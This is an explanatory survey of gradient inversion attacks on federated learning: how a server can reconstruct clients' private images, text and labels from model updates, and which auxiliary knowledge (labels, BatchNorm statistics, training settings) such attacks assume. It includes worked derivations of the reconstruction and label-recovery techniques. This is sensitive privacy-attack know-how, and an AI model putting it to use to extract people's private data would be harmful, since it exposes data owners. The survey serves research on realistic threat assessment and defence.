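# Auxiliary information in gradient leakage attacks: what attackers are assumed to know, and whether they can know it in practice

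## How gradients reveal data, and what counts as auxiliary information

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data that stay with their owners. Each owner (a "client", which may be a phone, a hospital or a bank) trains the model briefly on its own records and sends only the resulting changes to the model to a central server. The server combines the changes from many clients and sends out the improved model, and the process repeats. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, where typed messages and private photos are good training data that people would rather not upload.

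The raw data never leave the client, but the changes depend on the data, and someone who holds the changes can sometimes work backwards to the data. An attempt to do this is called a gradient leakage attack or gradient inversion attack. Researchers have rebuilt photographs and whole sentences this way, some almost perfectly. In many of the strongest results, though, the attacker also knew the labels of the pictures or statistics from inside the client's copy of the network, or had a large collection of similar pictures. This extra knowledge is called auxiliary information, and how far the published results apply to real systems depends a great deal on whether a real server could have it.

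### What the server receives

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a loss function measures how far the network's output is from the right answer, and the gradient gives how much the loss would change if each parameter increased slightly. Each training step moves the parameters in the direction opposite the gradient, and the learning rate, η, sets the size of the step.

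McMahan and colleagues described two protocols. In FedSGD the server sends the current parameters w to a selection of clients. Client k computes the gradient g_k of the loss on its own n_k examples and returns it. The server then averages the gradients, giving more weight to clients with more examples, and takes a single step:

w ← w − η · Σ (n_k / n) · g_k

where n is the total number of examples.

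FedAvg shifts most of the computation to the clients, because phones have spare processing power but slow uplinks. Each client splits its n_k examples into mini-batches of size B, passes over them E times, takes a gradient step after every mini-batch, and sends the final parameters to the server. A client therefore takes E · n_k / B steps before sending anything, which is 300 steps for 600 examples, mini-batches of 10 and five passes. In McMahan and colleagues' experiments, this approach cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100.

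The two protocols differ a lot for an attacker. Under FedAvg, the server gets the model update by subtracting the old parameters from the new ones. If the client took one plain gradient step, the update is the gradient times −η, so a server that knows η can divide to recover the gradient. After 300 steps, the update is a sum of 300 gradients, and the client computed all but the first at parameter values the server never sees. In *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey), Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) criticize the attack literature for often assuming the easy case, in which the client puts all its data into one batch and takes one step. The attacks in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (2026), for example, still target a single round of FedSGD.

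In most of this work, the attacker is the server itself. An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol and analyses what it receives. An active (or malicious) server alters the model or the protocol so that the clients' updates reveal more. *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) notes that active servers can reconstruct data more accurately, sometimes perfectly, but leave traces in the model that a client could find, which honest-but-curious servers do not. Researchers disagree about which kind is the greater concern. *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) considers the honest-but-curious server more realistic, while *Dealing Doubt* (Shi, Kotevska and colleagues, 2024) calls the malicious cases "realistic and far more privacy-infringing".

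### The simplest leak

McMahan and colleagues had already noted one leak in a footnote. If a text model has a separate weight for every word in the vocabulary, words the user never typed contribute nothing to the loss, so their gradients are zero. The non-zero gradients therefore show which words the user typed.

A single linear neuron with weights w and a bias b illustrates the mechanism behind much of what follows. For an input x, it computes z = w · x + b, and the rest of the network turns z into a loss. Let the error signal δ be the rate at which the loss changes with z. By the chain rule, the gradient for the weights is δ · x and the gradient for the bias is δ, so dividing the first by the second gives x.

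Suppose the private input is (2, 3) and the error signal is 0.5. The client sends a weight gradient of (1.0, 1.5) and a bias gradient of 0.5. The server divides the weight gradient by the bias gradient and recovers (2, 3) exactly, without needing the label or the loss function and without guessing. The division works whenever the error signal is not zero. *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Huang, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) credits Phong and colleagues (2017) with proving that reconstruction is possible for a single-layer network.

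If the batch also contains a second sample, (4, 1), with an error signal of 1.5, that sample's weight gradient is (6.0, 1.5) and its bias gradient is 1.5. The client sends only the sums over both samples, (7.0, 3.0) and 2.0. (Averages would give the same result, because the batch size cancels in the division.) The server again divides the weight gradient by the bias gradient and gets (3.5, 1.5). This is a mixture of the two samples, not either one. The error signals set the weights, which are one quarter for the first sample and three quarters for the second.

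The server cannot separate the two samples by arithmetic alone, because it has three numbers and six unknowns: two inputs of two values each, plus two error signals. Even if it knew both error signals, the pair (5, 0) and (3, 2) would produce the same gradient as the true pair. Auxiliary information narrows the possibilities. If the server knew that every value in the data lies between 1 and 4, it could rule out the pair containing (5, 0), along with every pair in which the first sample's first value is below 2. Many wrong pairs would remain, but a second fact about the data would narrow the range further.

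Real networks are in one respect easier to attack than this toy example, because a layer has many neurons and each mixes the samples in different proportions. With the common ReLU activation, which outputs zero for negative inputs, a sample that doesn't activate a neuron adds nothing to that neuron's gradient. So if only one sample in the batch activates a given neuron, the division returns that sample unmixed with the others, however large the batch. Carletti and colleagues explain that even a passive server can recover some data this way, and that active servers set the weights so that it happens often.

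Real networks are harder to attack in another respect. The division recovers the input to a layer, and deep inside the network that input is a set of processed features rather than the original photograph. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, also note that the division does not extend to convolutional layers, the standard building block of image models, because there the features far outnumber the weights. They therefore guessed the input instead of solving equations for it.

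### Gradient matching

The server has a copy of the model, so it can compute the gradient for any data it chooses. It can therefore make up data, compare their gradient with the client's, and adjust the data until the two gradients match. The 2019 algorithm works as follows.

1. Draw a dummy input and a dummy label at random. At this point the input is pure noise.
2. Feed them through the shared model and compute the dummy gradient.
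3. Measure the squared distance between the dummy gradient and the gradient the client sent.
4. Work out how that distance changes with every pixel of the dummy input and every entry of the dummy label, and shift them all in the direction that shrinks it.
5. Go back to step 2. Zhu and colleagues allowed 1,200 iterations for images and 100 for text.

The attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the data, the reverse of ordinary training. Step 4 requires the gradient of a gradient, so the model must be twice differentiable. Zhu and colleagues therefore replaced the ReLU activations in their image network with smooth sigmoid ones and removed its strides (the skips by which a convolution shrinks an image). They also attacked networks with random, untrained weights. Under those conditions, the attack recovered images from four standard datasets, including faces, with only a few stray pixels.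 For text, they matched word embeddings (the vectors that stand for words inside a language model) and then looked up the nearest words. Batches were harder because N samples can appear in any of N! orders with the same gradient, and the optimizer keeps shifting between them. Updating one sample at a time helped, and the attack then worked on batches of up to eight.

Later attacks have a common form. The attacker looks for the data x that minimize

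D(∇L(x, y), g) + α · R(x)

Here g is the client's gradient, ∇L(x, y) is the gradient of the guessed data x with labels y, and D is a distance between the two. R is a regularizer, a penalty on guesses that look wrong for reasons other than their gradient, and α sets its weight. Zhu and colleagues used squared distance and no R. In 2020 Jonas Geiping and colleagues instead used cosine distance, which compares only the directions of the gradients, and total variation as R. Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it is higher for static than for a typical photograph. With those two changes, the attack reconstructed a single image from ImageNet, a large collection of full-sized photographs.

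Each kind of auxiliary information affects a specific part of this formula. Known labels fix y, so the attacker only has to find x. R can include general knowledge about images and statistics from the network's normalization layers. An image generator trained on similar data restricts x to images it can produce. An attacker who knows details of the client's training can compute the dummy update by imitating many local steps instead of one.

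*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Hoseini and colleagues, 2025) describes the formula as essentially unchanged since 2019, with modern attacks differing mainly in what the attacker is allowed to do and assumed to know. Comparing two attacks therefore often means comparing two sets of assumptions.

Researchers disagree about why gradient matching so often needs help. One explanation is the ambiguity in the toy example. Du and colleagues present a theorem that when the values in a batch outnumber the model's parameters, some other data give the same gradient as the true data. Their proof relies on a first-order approximation. ResNet-18, a small image network common in these experiments, has about 11 million parameters, and a 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values, so the theorem applies only to batches of roughly 3,600 such images or more. Attacks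 fail at much smaller batch sizes. Du and colleagues expect the practical limit to be far lower than the theorem's because networks are sparse and attackers have finite computing power.

Fan and colleagues think that most failures blamed on ambiguity, meaning that many different batches fit the same gradient, are really due to bad optimization. They ran a standard attack on single images, against a small ReLU network, and got noisy pictures whose gradients seemed very close to the true one. They say the search stopped before it reached a solution, so the noisy pictures are not alternative solutions. Their test covers only batches of one, where ambiguity should be mildest, so it does not settle the matter for larger batches. An attacker needs outside knowledge to identify the right batch if many really do fit the gradient, but a better search could replace some of that knowledge if the search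 is merely getting stuck.

### Ranking what an attacker might know

Auxiliary information is anything the attacker uses beyond the model, the client's update, the shape of the data and the number of samples. The server has those four items because of its role. It distributes the model and receives the update, and under McMahan's protocols it needs each client's sample count to weight the average.

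Assuming the attacker has any other information requires an argument that the attacker could get it. Du and colleagues' ranking, presented at USENIX Security 2025, is the most systematic attempt at such an argument. It orders assumptions by how easily a server in a practical system could satisfy them.

| Level | What the attacker has or does | Du and colleagues' reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0: basic information | The gradient, the model, the dimensions of the data and the number of samples | The server has ready access to all of it |
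| 1: priors | General regularities, such as the smoothness of neighbouring pixels, or patterns noticed in gradients | Easy for anyone to obtain |
| 2: data distribution | The statistical character of the client's data, used to train a generator | Clients need not disclose it, though a server that knows the task may sometimes approximate it from open datasets, such as public face photos for a face task |
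| 3: client-side training details | Local learning rate, number of passes, mini-batch size, optimizer | Typically unavailable to the server |
| 4: BatchNorm statistics | Means and variances of the private batch inside the network's batch normalization layers | Clients typically need not upload them, and designers can easily replace these layers |
| 5: malicious behaviour | The server alters the protocol or the model | Clients can easily detect it |

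Du and colleagues call Levels 0 and 1 easily accessible, Levels 2 to 4 strong assumptions, and Level 5 "over-assumed". The levels are not cumulative, and many attacks use Level 4 without Level 3.

This is a useful map, but the placements are the authors' judgement, argued for in a few sentences each, and other researchers dispute most of the upper half. On Level 2, *GUIDE* (2025), which presents an attack that uses such data, assumes that suitable public datasets exist for several learning tasks. Fan and colleagues argue that gathering data like the client's is hard, especially in fields such as healthcare where data are scarce. Earlier work by McMahan and colleagues supports them. It recommended federated learning for problems where real client data are better than any proxy data a company can get, and gave the example that people's phone photos probably look little like those on Flickr.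 In such cases, the lack of good proxy data that makes federated learning worthwhile also leaves the attacker with poor substitute data.

Fan and colleagues contradict the ranking on Level 3. They count the learning rate and batch size among the things a server knows under the basic protocol. McMahan's pseudocode supports this, since it has one batch size, one number of passes and one learning rate for every client. The same reasoning would not apply to a client that picks its own settings.

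Level 4 depends on how the system is configured. Valadi and colleagues observe that in some deployments clients share their running averages of these statistics, which lets a server that sees two consecutive rounds calculate the exact values for the private batch.

The evidence on how easily clients can detect Level 5 attacks is mixed. In August 2025, Carletti, Foggia and colleagues warned in *SoK*, another survey with the same short title, that newer attacks use model changes that are hard to detect. A few months later, the same group built checks that clients can run on the models they receive, and these caught all four of the recent attacks they tried. So "easily detect" may be right if clients run such checks. Level 5 also fits poorly in a ranking of access, because any server can alter the model it sends out, and what deters it is the risk of getting caught.

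The ranking also has two gaps. First, known labels have no level of their own, although Huang and colleagues treat them as one of the two strong assumptions behind the best attacks at the time. Second, attacks can be ranked only by the assumptions someone has noticed. Du and colleagues place Geiping's 2020 attack under Levels 0, 1 and 3, but Huang and colleagues had already found in its code that it also received the exact BatchNorm statistics of the private batch, which is Level 4.

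### Measuring how good a reconstruction is

Researchers need a score for an attack's output to measure how much worse the attack performs without a given piece of knowledge. Three such scores are common for images.

PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) expresses the average squared difference between pixels on a logarithmic scale in decibels, with higher values for closer matches. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an average squared error of 0.1 gives 10 decibels and 0.01 gives 20. SSIM (structural similarity) compares brightness, contrast and structure in small patches, and identical images score 1. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) measures the distance between a trained neural network's internal representations of the two images, so lower scores mean closer matches. It is meant to follow human perception better than pixel arithmetic does.

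None of these metrics measures privacy directly. Valadi and colleagues attacked several modern image networks and got an SSIM of 0.387 on one, where parts of the picture were recognizable, and 0.343 on another, where only faint traces of the overall colour came through. The scores are close, but an attacker learns much more from the first reconstruction. Carletti and colleagues warn in their survey that similarity scores often underestimate the risk from approximate reconstructions. The scores can also overstate the risk. In Du and colleagues' tests on pictures of clocks, the attacks recovered the outline of the clock but not the time it showed.

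Differing thresholds are a bigger problem when comparing studies. Du and colleagues treat an image as unrecognizable when its LPIPS is above 0.1. Huang and colleagues, who also attack a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10 (a dataset of small colour pictures), report that their attack recovers single images "well" at an average LPIPS of 0.19. At 0.45, with batches of 16 and 32, they still find the results visually similar to the originals. Nearly all of these reconstructions would count as failures under Du and colleagues' threshold. Du and colleagues do not apply it strictly themselves. In their experiment on local training steps, one attack scores 0.1231 after two steps, but they still count two steps as a case where the attacker can reconstruct the data.

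Averages also hide variation between images. Huang's average of 0.19 for single images includes a best case of 0.02 and has a standard deviation of 0.16, so it combines near-perfect copies with poor ones. Du and colleagues defend averaging on the ground that images in a batch tend to come out about equally well, but their own check is less reassuring. They counted an image as leaked if its PSNR was above 18 and its LPIPS below 0.1. For one attack on batches of 20, about 4% of the images met that test, but the chance of reconstructing the most exposed image in the batch was 47.5%. LPIPS values also depend on the network that supplies the representations, so the same score of 0.15 in two studies may correspond to quite different pictures. Comparisons are safer within a single study, between the same attack with and without a given piece of knowledge.

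## Known or inferred labels

An image classifier trains on pictures, each with a label that gives its class. The client sends neither the pictures nor the labels to the server, so the attacker starts without both. Zhu and colleagues' 2019 attack estimated the two together and often produced the wrong label. Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020), in *iDLG*, reran that attack on single images and a small untrained network. The attack found the right label 89.9% of the time for handwritten digits, 83.3% for CIFAR-100 (small colour pictures in 100 classes) and 79.1% for a set of face photos with 5,749 classes.

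A wrong label distorts the dummy gradient in every layer, because backpropagation starts from the difference between the prediction and the label. The search then alters the image to compensate, which badly degrades the reconstruction. Fixing the correct label first avoids this and speeds up the search. In one face example from Zhao and colleagues, the attack needed 90 iterations instead of 200 to reach similar quality.

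Labels also help with the ordering problem that slowed the 2019 attack on batches. If four samples belong to four different classes and the attacker assigns one class to each dummy picture, only one of the 24 possible orders remains.

Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020), in *Inverting Gradients*, treated the labels as known. They justified this briefly by noting that Zhao and colleagues had shown how to compute labels from the gradient. But that method needs a separate gradient for each sample, and Geiping and colleagues also attacked gradients averaged over as many as 100 images. In their mini-batch experiments, they used only images with different labels, because the order of images of the same class is ambiguous even when the labels are known.

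According to Du and colleagues, most later attacks also assume that the labels are known or can be reliably inferred. Chen and Vikalo (2024), in *Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning*, call this assumption unrealistic and single out attacks that use pretrained image generators on batches of 32. Labels can also be worth stealing for their own sake, and Du and colleagues give the example of a user's purchase history.

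### The sign rule

For a single sample, the label is easy to read off the gradient. The last layer of a classifier computes a score z_i for each class i, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is −log p_c, where c is the true class. Written in terms of the scores, it is

loss = −z_c + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

The derivative of the second term with respect to z_i is p_i. The derivative of the first term is −1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. The gradient for z_i is therefore p_i − 1 if i is the true class and p_i otherwise. The layer adds a bias b_i to each score, so the bias gradient, which the client does send, has the same values.

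Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so only the true class has a negative entry in the bias gradient. For example, if the network predicts (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and class 2 is correct, the bias gradient is (0.2, −0.5, 0.3), and the server can identify class 2 from the negative entry.

If the layer has no bias, the server can use the weights. The weight gradient for class i is the loss gradient with respect to that class's logit, multiplied by a, the last layer's input feature vector. After a ReLU or sigmoid activation, those features are never negative, so the nonzero entries of the weight gradient have the same sign as the logit gradient. With other activations, the server looks for the one class whose weight gradient points in the opposite direction from all the others.

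The rule recovered every label in Zhao and colleagues' tests, and in principle it holds for any architecture at any stage of training. Wang, Liang and He (2024), in *Towards Eliminating Hard Label Constraints in Gradient Inversion Attacks*, found a small exception. On three datasets, the rule's accuracy was between 95.6% and 100%. It failed when the network assigned all its probability to a wrong class. In that case only two classes have non-zero weight gradients, which point in opposite directions, and comparing them does not show which class is the true one. Their analysis covers a last layer without a bias. A bias gradient would identify the true class, because its sign is unambiguous.

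### Batches and repeated labels

When a client averages the gradient over a batch of B samples, the entry for class i becomes

g_i = p̄_i − N_i / B

where p̄_i is the mean probability the network gives class i across the batch, and N_i is the number of samples that belong to it. The entry is negative only if the class's share of the batch exceeds its mean predicted probability.

Take four samples with labels 1, 1, 2 and 3, and a network that gives each of three classes a probability of 1/3. The gradient is

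- class 1: 1/3 − 2/4 = −1/6
- class 2: 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12
- class 3: 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12

Only class 1 is negative. The sign rule misses classes 2 and 3, and it doesn't reveal that class 1 occurs twice.

*See through Gradients* (2021), by Hongxu Yin and colleagues, made an early attempt to infer the labels of a whole batch. According to *AFGI* (2024), the method takes the smallest value in each class's weight gradient and, for a batch of K samples, picks the K classes with the lowest values. This works only if no class repeats within the batch. With 1,000 equally frequent classes, about two thirds of random batches of 48 samples contain a repeated class.

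Counting the labels works better than picking classes. Rearranging the formula gives

N_i = B · (p̄_i − g_i)

In the example, the count is 4 × (1/3 + 1/6) = 2 for class 1 and 4 × (1/3 − 1/12) = 1 for each of classes 2 and 3. For a single gradient, these counts are all the attacker needs to know about the labels. It can assign the labels to its dummy pictures in any order, because the order of the reconstructed pictures doesn't matter.

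The server knows B and g_i but has to estimate p̄_i, which depends on the private pictures. Here 1/3 was a good guess because an untrained network makes roughly uniform predictions. *GDBR* (2024), an attack on clients that encrypt part of their gradient, uses the same formula. It assumes that the network's predictions are similar across the batch and rounds the results to whole numbers that add up to B.

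Rounding gives the correct value for each count if the estimate of p̄_i is off by less than 1/(2B). This margin shrinks as batches grow, from 0.125 for a batch of 4 to about 0.002 for a batch of 256.

*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* finds each label after recovering the input, rather than before. Once the attack has recovered a sample's input exactly, it can compute the network's prediction, so the label is the only unknown left in that sample's contribution to the first layer's bias gradient. The attack tries every class and keeps the one that fits best. This label search needs no auxiliary data, but the label comes too late to help recover the input.

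### Trained models, local steps and skewed data

Training makes the counts harder to recover. If the network in the example has learned to give the true class a probability of 0.9 and each of the other two 0.05, the gradient for the same batch shrinks to (−0.025, 0.0125, 0.0125), which is 15% of its former size. A server that still assumed uniform predictions would calculate counts of 1.43, 1.28 and 1.28, which is close to an even split.

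If the server knows how confident the network typically is, it can still solve the problem. Each sample of class i now contributes −0.1 to the entry for i, and every other sample contributes 0.05:

4 · g_i = −0.1 · N_i + 0.05 · (4 − N_i)

This again gives 2, 1 and 1. Chen and Vikalo's method, RLU, is a larger version of this calculation. The server runs an auxiliary dataset of labelled examples through the model to estimate, for every pair of classes, the average probability that the model gives to one class when the true class is the other. RLU then finds the counts that best fit the update.

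Label counts are harder to recover when the client takes several local steps, because the network's confidence changes between steps and the server has only the first and last versions of the model. RLU estimates the counts, simulates how the network's scores would change at each step, and compares the predicted final confidence with the returned model's confidence. It then corrects the estimate and repeats, five times in the experiments.

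Chen and Vikalo tested RLU on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, against three earlier methods: ZLG, LLG and iRLG (2023). ZLG comes from *Towards General Deep Leakage in Federated Learning* (2021), which extended label recovery to batches with any mix of labels. LLG relies on non-negative activations. Chen and Vikalo gave ZLG and LLG the same auxiliary data as RLU and marked these versions with a plus sign. The numbers are percentages of labels recovered.

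| Setting | LLG+ | ZLG+ | iRLG | RLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One local epoch, moderate skew | 98.1 | 98.2 | 97.9 | 100 |
| Ten local epochs, moderate skew | 87.5 | 86.6 | 71.7 | 94.6 |
| Ten local epochs, strong skew | 76.6 | 74.7 | 44.9 | 96.1 |
| Ten local epochs, little skew | 94.1 | 94.4 | 82.0 | 93.1 |

"Skew" here means that clients hold different mixes of classes. Wang, Hugh and Li, in *More Than Enough Is Too Much* (2024), argue that skew makes label estimation harder in production, because a client with few classes will have many repeated labels. The table supports this for the three older methods, but RLU does slightly better on strongly skewed data, so skew alone is not a dependable protection.

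In Chen and Vikalo's formulas, each of the ten "epochs" is one step on one sampled batch, so these clients take only ten steps, compared with 300 for the FedAvg client described earlier.

The older methods also lose accuracy with some activation functions and optimizer settings. On a dataset of house-number photos, LLG+ recovered 98.4% of labels from a network with ReLU activations but 6.3% from one with tanh activations, which can be negative. When clients used heavy momentum (an optimizer setting that carries part of each step over into the next), iRLG fell to 11.4% on the same dataset, while RLU recovered 91.6%. RLU corrects for momentum, so the server has to know that clients use it and how much.

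Every method in the comparison recovers labels less accurately as the model's accuracy improves. RLU recovers about 80% of the labels once the model reaches 80% accuracy. A well-trained network produces small gradients, so small errors in the estimates cause large errors in the counts.

RLU therefore needs the labelled dataset as well as the client's batch size, learning rate and number of epochs, which a server knows if it sets them for every client. Chen and Vikalo normally used 100 labelled examples per class, but using only five lowered accuracy by at most 3.1 percentage points. A server can easily find five labelled pictures of each kind of animal, but five confirmed scans of each rare disease would be harder to get.

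The model's errors on the auxiliary examples also have to resemble its errors on the private ones. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) attacked the combined update from a round of FedAvg with up to ten clients, and used 96 public sketches per class to estimate a typical gradient for each class. The model already classified most of these sketches correctly, so their gradients were small. Estimates from such sketches can mislead the attacker about clients whose drawings the model misclassifies.

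### Smoothed and mixed labels

The sign rule assumes a hard label, with 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. Many training pipelines soften their labels to make models more robust. Label smoothing moves a little weight from the true class to the others. Mixup trains on a blend of two images and blends their labels in the same proportions.

Softening the labels can reverse the signs of the gradient with respect to the logits. Suppose the smoothed label is (0.05, 0.9, 0.05) and a confident network predicts (0.025, 0.95, 0.025). The gradient is then (−0.025, 0.05, −0.025), so the true class has the only positive entry instead of the only negative one, as with a hard label. Mixup also makes the rounding step unreliable for batches, because the class totals are no longer whole numbers.

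Wang, Liang and He found that, for a single image, the last layer's gradient fits many valid labels equally well if that layer has no bias. The weight gradient gives the features that entered the layer only up to an unknown scale, and each possible scale implies different predictions and a different label. The entries of each label always add up to 1, and over a range of scales none of them is negative, so all the labels in that range are valid.

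The attacker therefore has to know what kind of label to expect. Under label smoothing all entries but one are equal, and under mixup all but two are. Wang, Liang and He search for the scale that brings the label closest to this pattern. With a ResNet-50 on three datasets, they recovered between 97.6% and 100% of the softened labels. Their worst result was 88.3%, for mixup on an untrained AlexNet (an older image network).

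A bias in the last layer removes the ambiguity for a single image. The server divides the weight gradient by the bias gradient, as with the single neuron earlier, and gets the features exactly. It then feeds the features through the last layer to get the prediction p. Subtracting the bias gradient from p gives the label, hard or soft, and the server doesn't need to know how the client softened it.

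### How much the labels are worth

Wang, Liang and He also measured how the label affects the reconstructed image. They attacked single CIFAR-10 images with a small network, using a known label, a hard label from the sign rule, or a label guessed alongside the image, as in the 2019 attack. Their PSNR scores for mixup follow, in decibels, where higher is better.

| Distance between gradients | Network | Known label | Hard label from sign rule | Label guessed jointly |
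|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | Untrained | 28.27 | 10.70 | 24.26 |
| Squared | Trained | 19.28 | 9.34 | 16.93 |
| Cosine | Untrained | 25.76 | 23.01 | 26.45 |
| Cosine | Trained | 24.56 | 15.51 | 22.71 |

Not knowing the label lowers the quality of the reconstructed image by up to 4 decibels, though in one case the attack did slightly better without it. Holding an incorrect label fixed during the search lowers quality by up to 17.6 decibels, so an attacker who is unsure of the labels may do better to let the search adjust them. When Wang, Liang and He used cosine distance, they got their best images by starting from the recovered label and letting the search refine it.

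Single images are the easy case, and there is less evidence for batches. Huang and colleagues attacked a batch of 16 CIFAR-10 images twice, once with the labels known and once reconstructing the labels together with the images. The reconstructed images were visibly worse when the labels were unknown. They show this for only one batch and don't score the difference, although they do score the effect of hiding BatchNorm statistics. They also describe joint reconstruction as the worst case for the attacker. An attacker who first worked out how many images had each label would probably get results between the two.

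Chen and Vikalo compared image reconstruction using labels inferred by RLU with reconstruction that guesses the labels and images jointly, on batches of nine. The RLU labels gave higher PSNR and lower LPIPS, but they report only the best batch. They also attribute joint guessing to Geiping and colleagues, whose attack assumes the labels are known.

Valadi and colleagues gave their attacker all the labels because they think labels in small batches are typically easy to recover, as long as the update doesn't mix several examples of one class. Most of the modern networks they tested still resisted the attack, even with one image per update. Generous assumptions like this strengthen a negative result, because an attacker with less information would hardly have done better, but they weaken a positive result, because the attack may depend on them.

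Huang and colleagues agree that problems start when a class repeats within a batch, so the disagreement is largely about how often that happens, which depends on the batch size and the number of classes. If classes are equally common, about half of all batches of four contain a repeat when there are ten classes, but fewer than 1% do when there are 1,000. Huang's batch of 16 from ten classes was certain to contain repeats, while Valadi's main tests used single images from ImageNet.

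Label-counting methods have since made repeated labels less of a problem, at least early in training. The server can infer the label of a single hard-labeled sample from the gradient and the model alone. For one step on a batch with an untrained network, the only other things it needs are the batch size and the knowledge that such a network predicts almost uniformly. Both cases belong at Level 0 or 1 in Du and colleagues' ranking, and an experiment that supplies the labels in either case gives the attacker very little that it couldn't infer.

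Knowing the labels is a substantive assumption when the model is well trained or the client takes many local steps. To infer labels under those conditions, the server needs labelled examples of every class and the client's training settings (roughly Levels 2 and 3), and it may still get a fifth of the labels wrong. An attack that starts from perfect labels therefore has information that no published counting method reliably provides under those conditions.

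## Batch normalization statistics

Many image networks contain batch normalization (BatchNorm) layers, which rescale features using their mean and variance over the current batch. These statistics depend on the private images, and in some federated systems clients send the server enough information to calculate them. An attacker can then use the statistics from each BatchNorm layer in addition to the gradient.

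### What the layer computes

A convolutional network turns a picture into a set of channels, each of which records how strongly one pattern appears at each position. In training mode, a BatchNorm layer takes all of a channel's values, across every picture in the batch and every position, and computes their mean μ and variance σ². It then replaces each value x with

γ · (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are ordinary parameters that the network learns.

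Suppose a channel contains the values 0.2, 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4. Their mean is 0.80 and their variance is 0.20, so the layer turns them into −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34 before applying γ and β. Changing any one value would shift the mean and therefore change all four outputs.

A finished model may have to classify one picture at a time, so in inference mode the layer uses stored statistics instead of the current batch's. It builds these up during training as running averages:

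stored mean ← (1 − ρ) · stored mean + ρ · batch mean

The momentum, ρ, is 0.1 by default, so if the stored mean was 0.50 before the example batch, it becomes 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.53. The variance is updated the same way.

The two modes give different results for the same pictures. With a stored mean of 0.50 and a stored variance of 0.25, inference mode turns the four values into −0.6, 0.2, 1.0 and 1.8. The loss and the gradient also differ, so an attacker who normalizes a guess differently from the client can guess the right pictures and still compute the wrong gradient.

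### How the statistics narrow the search

The two-sample example from the first section shows how much the statistics can add. The private samples were (2, 3) and (4, 1), and dividing the gradients gave the server only the mixture (3.5, 1.5). Suppose the server also learns that the samples' first values have mean 3 and variance 1, and their second values have mean 2 and variance 1. The first values must then be 2 and 4, and the second values 1 and 3, which leaves two possible batches: (2, 3) with (4, 1), or (2, 1) with (4, 3). For the mixture's first value to be 3.5, the sample starting with 2 must have weight one quarter and the sample starting with 4 must have weight three quarters. With those weights, the second values average 1.5 in the first batch and 2.5 in the other, so the first batch matches the mixture and is the right one.

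Batch normalization statistics help an attacker less as the batch grows, because each channel has only one mean and one variance regardless of the number of images. A standard ResNet-18 normalizes 4,800 channels and so has 9,600 statistics, while the number of pixel values to recover rises from 3,072 for one CIFAR-10 image to 49,152 for a batch of 16. The statistics are also averaged over positions, so they indicate how strongly a pattern appears in the batch but not where.

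*See through Gradients* introduced the statistics into gradient matching as a penalty, which it took from DeepInversion, a method for generating pictures from a trained network. The penalty is one form of the regularizer R:

R_BN(x) = Σ_l ‖μ_l(x) − μ_l‖ + Σ_l ‖σ²_l(x) − σ²_l‖

Here μ_l(x) and σ²_l(x) are the means and variances that the guessed pictures x produce at layer l, and μ_l and σ²_l are the reference values the attacker holds. The sums run over all BatchNorm layers. The penalty is zero when the guess reproduces the reference statistics in every layer.

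The reference values can be the private batch's exact statistics or the averages stored in the model. On a batch of eight ImageNet pictures and a ResNet-50, the attack in *See through Gradients* reached an LPIPS of 0.484 with exact statistics and 0.633 with stored averages (lower is better). DeepInversion, which was given the correct labels but no gradient, scored 0.728, and its pictures had little visible connection to the private ones. Using stored averages instead of exact statistics therefore reduced the attack's lead over DeepInversion by more than half. The stored averages were also unusually good substitutes, because the network had been training on ImageNet, where the private pictures came from.

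### How much an attack loses without them

Huang and colleagues tested Geiping's attack under three conditions:

- **Exact statistics.** The attacker normalizes the guessed pictures with the private batch's own means and variances.
- **Stored averages as a stand-in.** The attacker normalizes the guess with averages over all the training data.
- **Inferred statistics.** The attacker normalizes the guess with the guess's own statistics, recalculating them as the pictures change, and adds the penalty above to keep them near the stored averages.

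On a batch of 16 CIFAR-10 pictures, the stand-in statistics gave poor reconstructions. Normalizing the true pictures with the wrong statistics doesn't reproduce the client's gradient, so the search has the wrong target. Inferring the statistics gave much better reconstructions, though they lacked some details that the attacker recovered with the exact statistics.

The appendix has average scores for 50 CIFAR-10 pictures. The attacker knew the labels in every case.

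| Batch size | Statistics | Average LPIPS | Best picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Known | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| 16 | Unknown | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| 32 | Known | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| 32 | Unknown | 0.48 | 0.29 |

The average losses of 0.08 and 0.03 are no larger than the standard deviation between pictures (0.08 to 0.11). The 0.08 figure may also be too large, because the main results table gives 0.45 instead of 0.41 for batches of 16 with known statistics. The most exposed picture gains more protection than the average one, about 0.1 at either batch size. Hiding the statistics therefore weakens the attack on small pictures but does not stop it.

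The effect was much larger on a single full-sized ImageNet picture. The attack worked with exact statistics but returned nothing recognizable with inferred ones. Huang and colleagues chose the picture their attack reconstructed best and showed the best of five runs, so the failure isn't due to an unlucky choice of picture or run. However, they give no score for the result, and one picture is weak evidence for large images in general.

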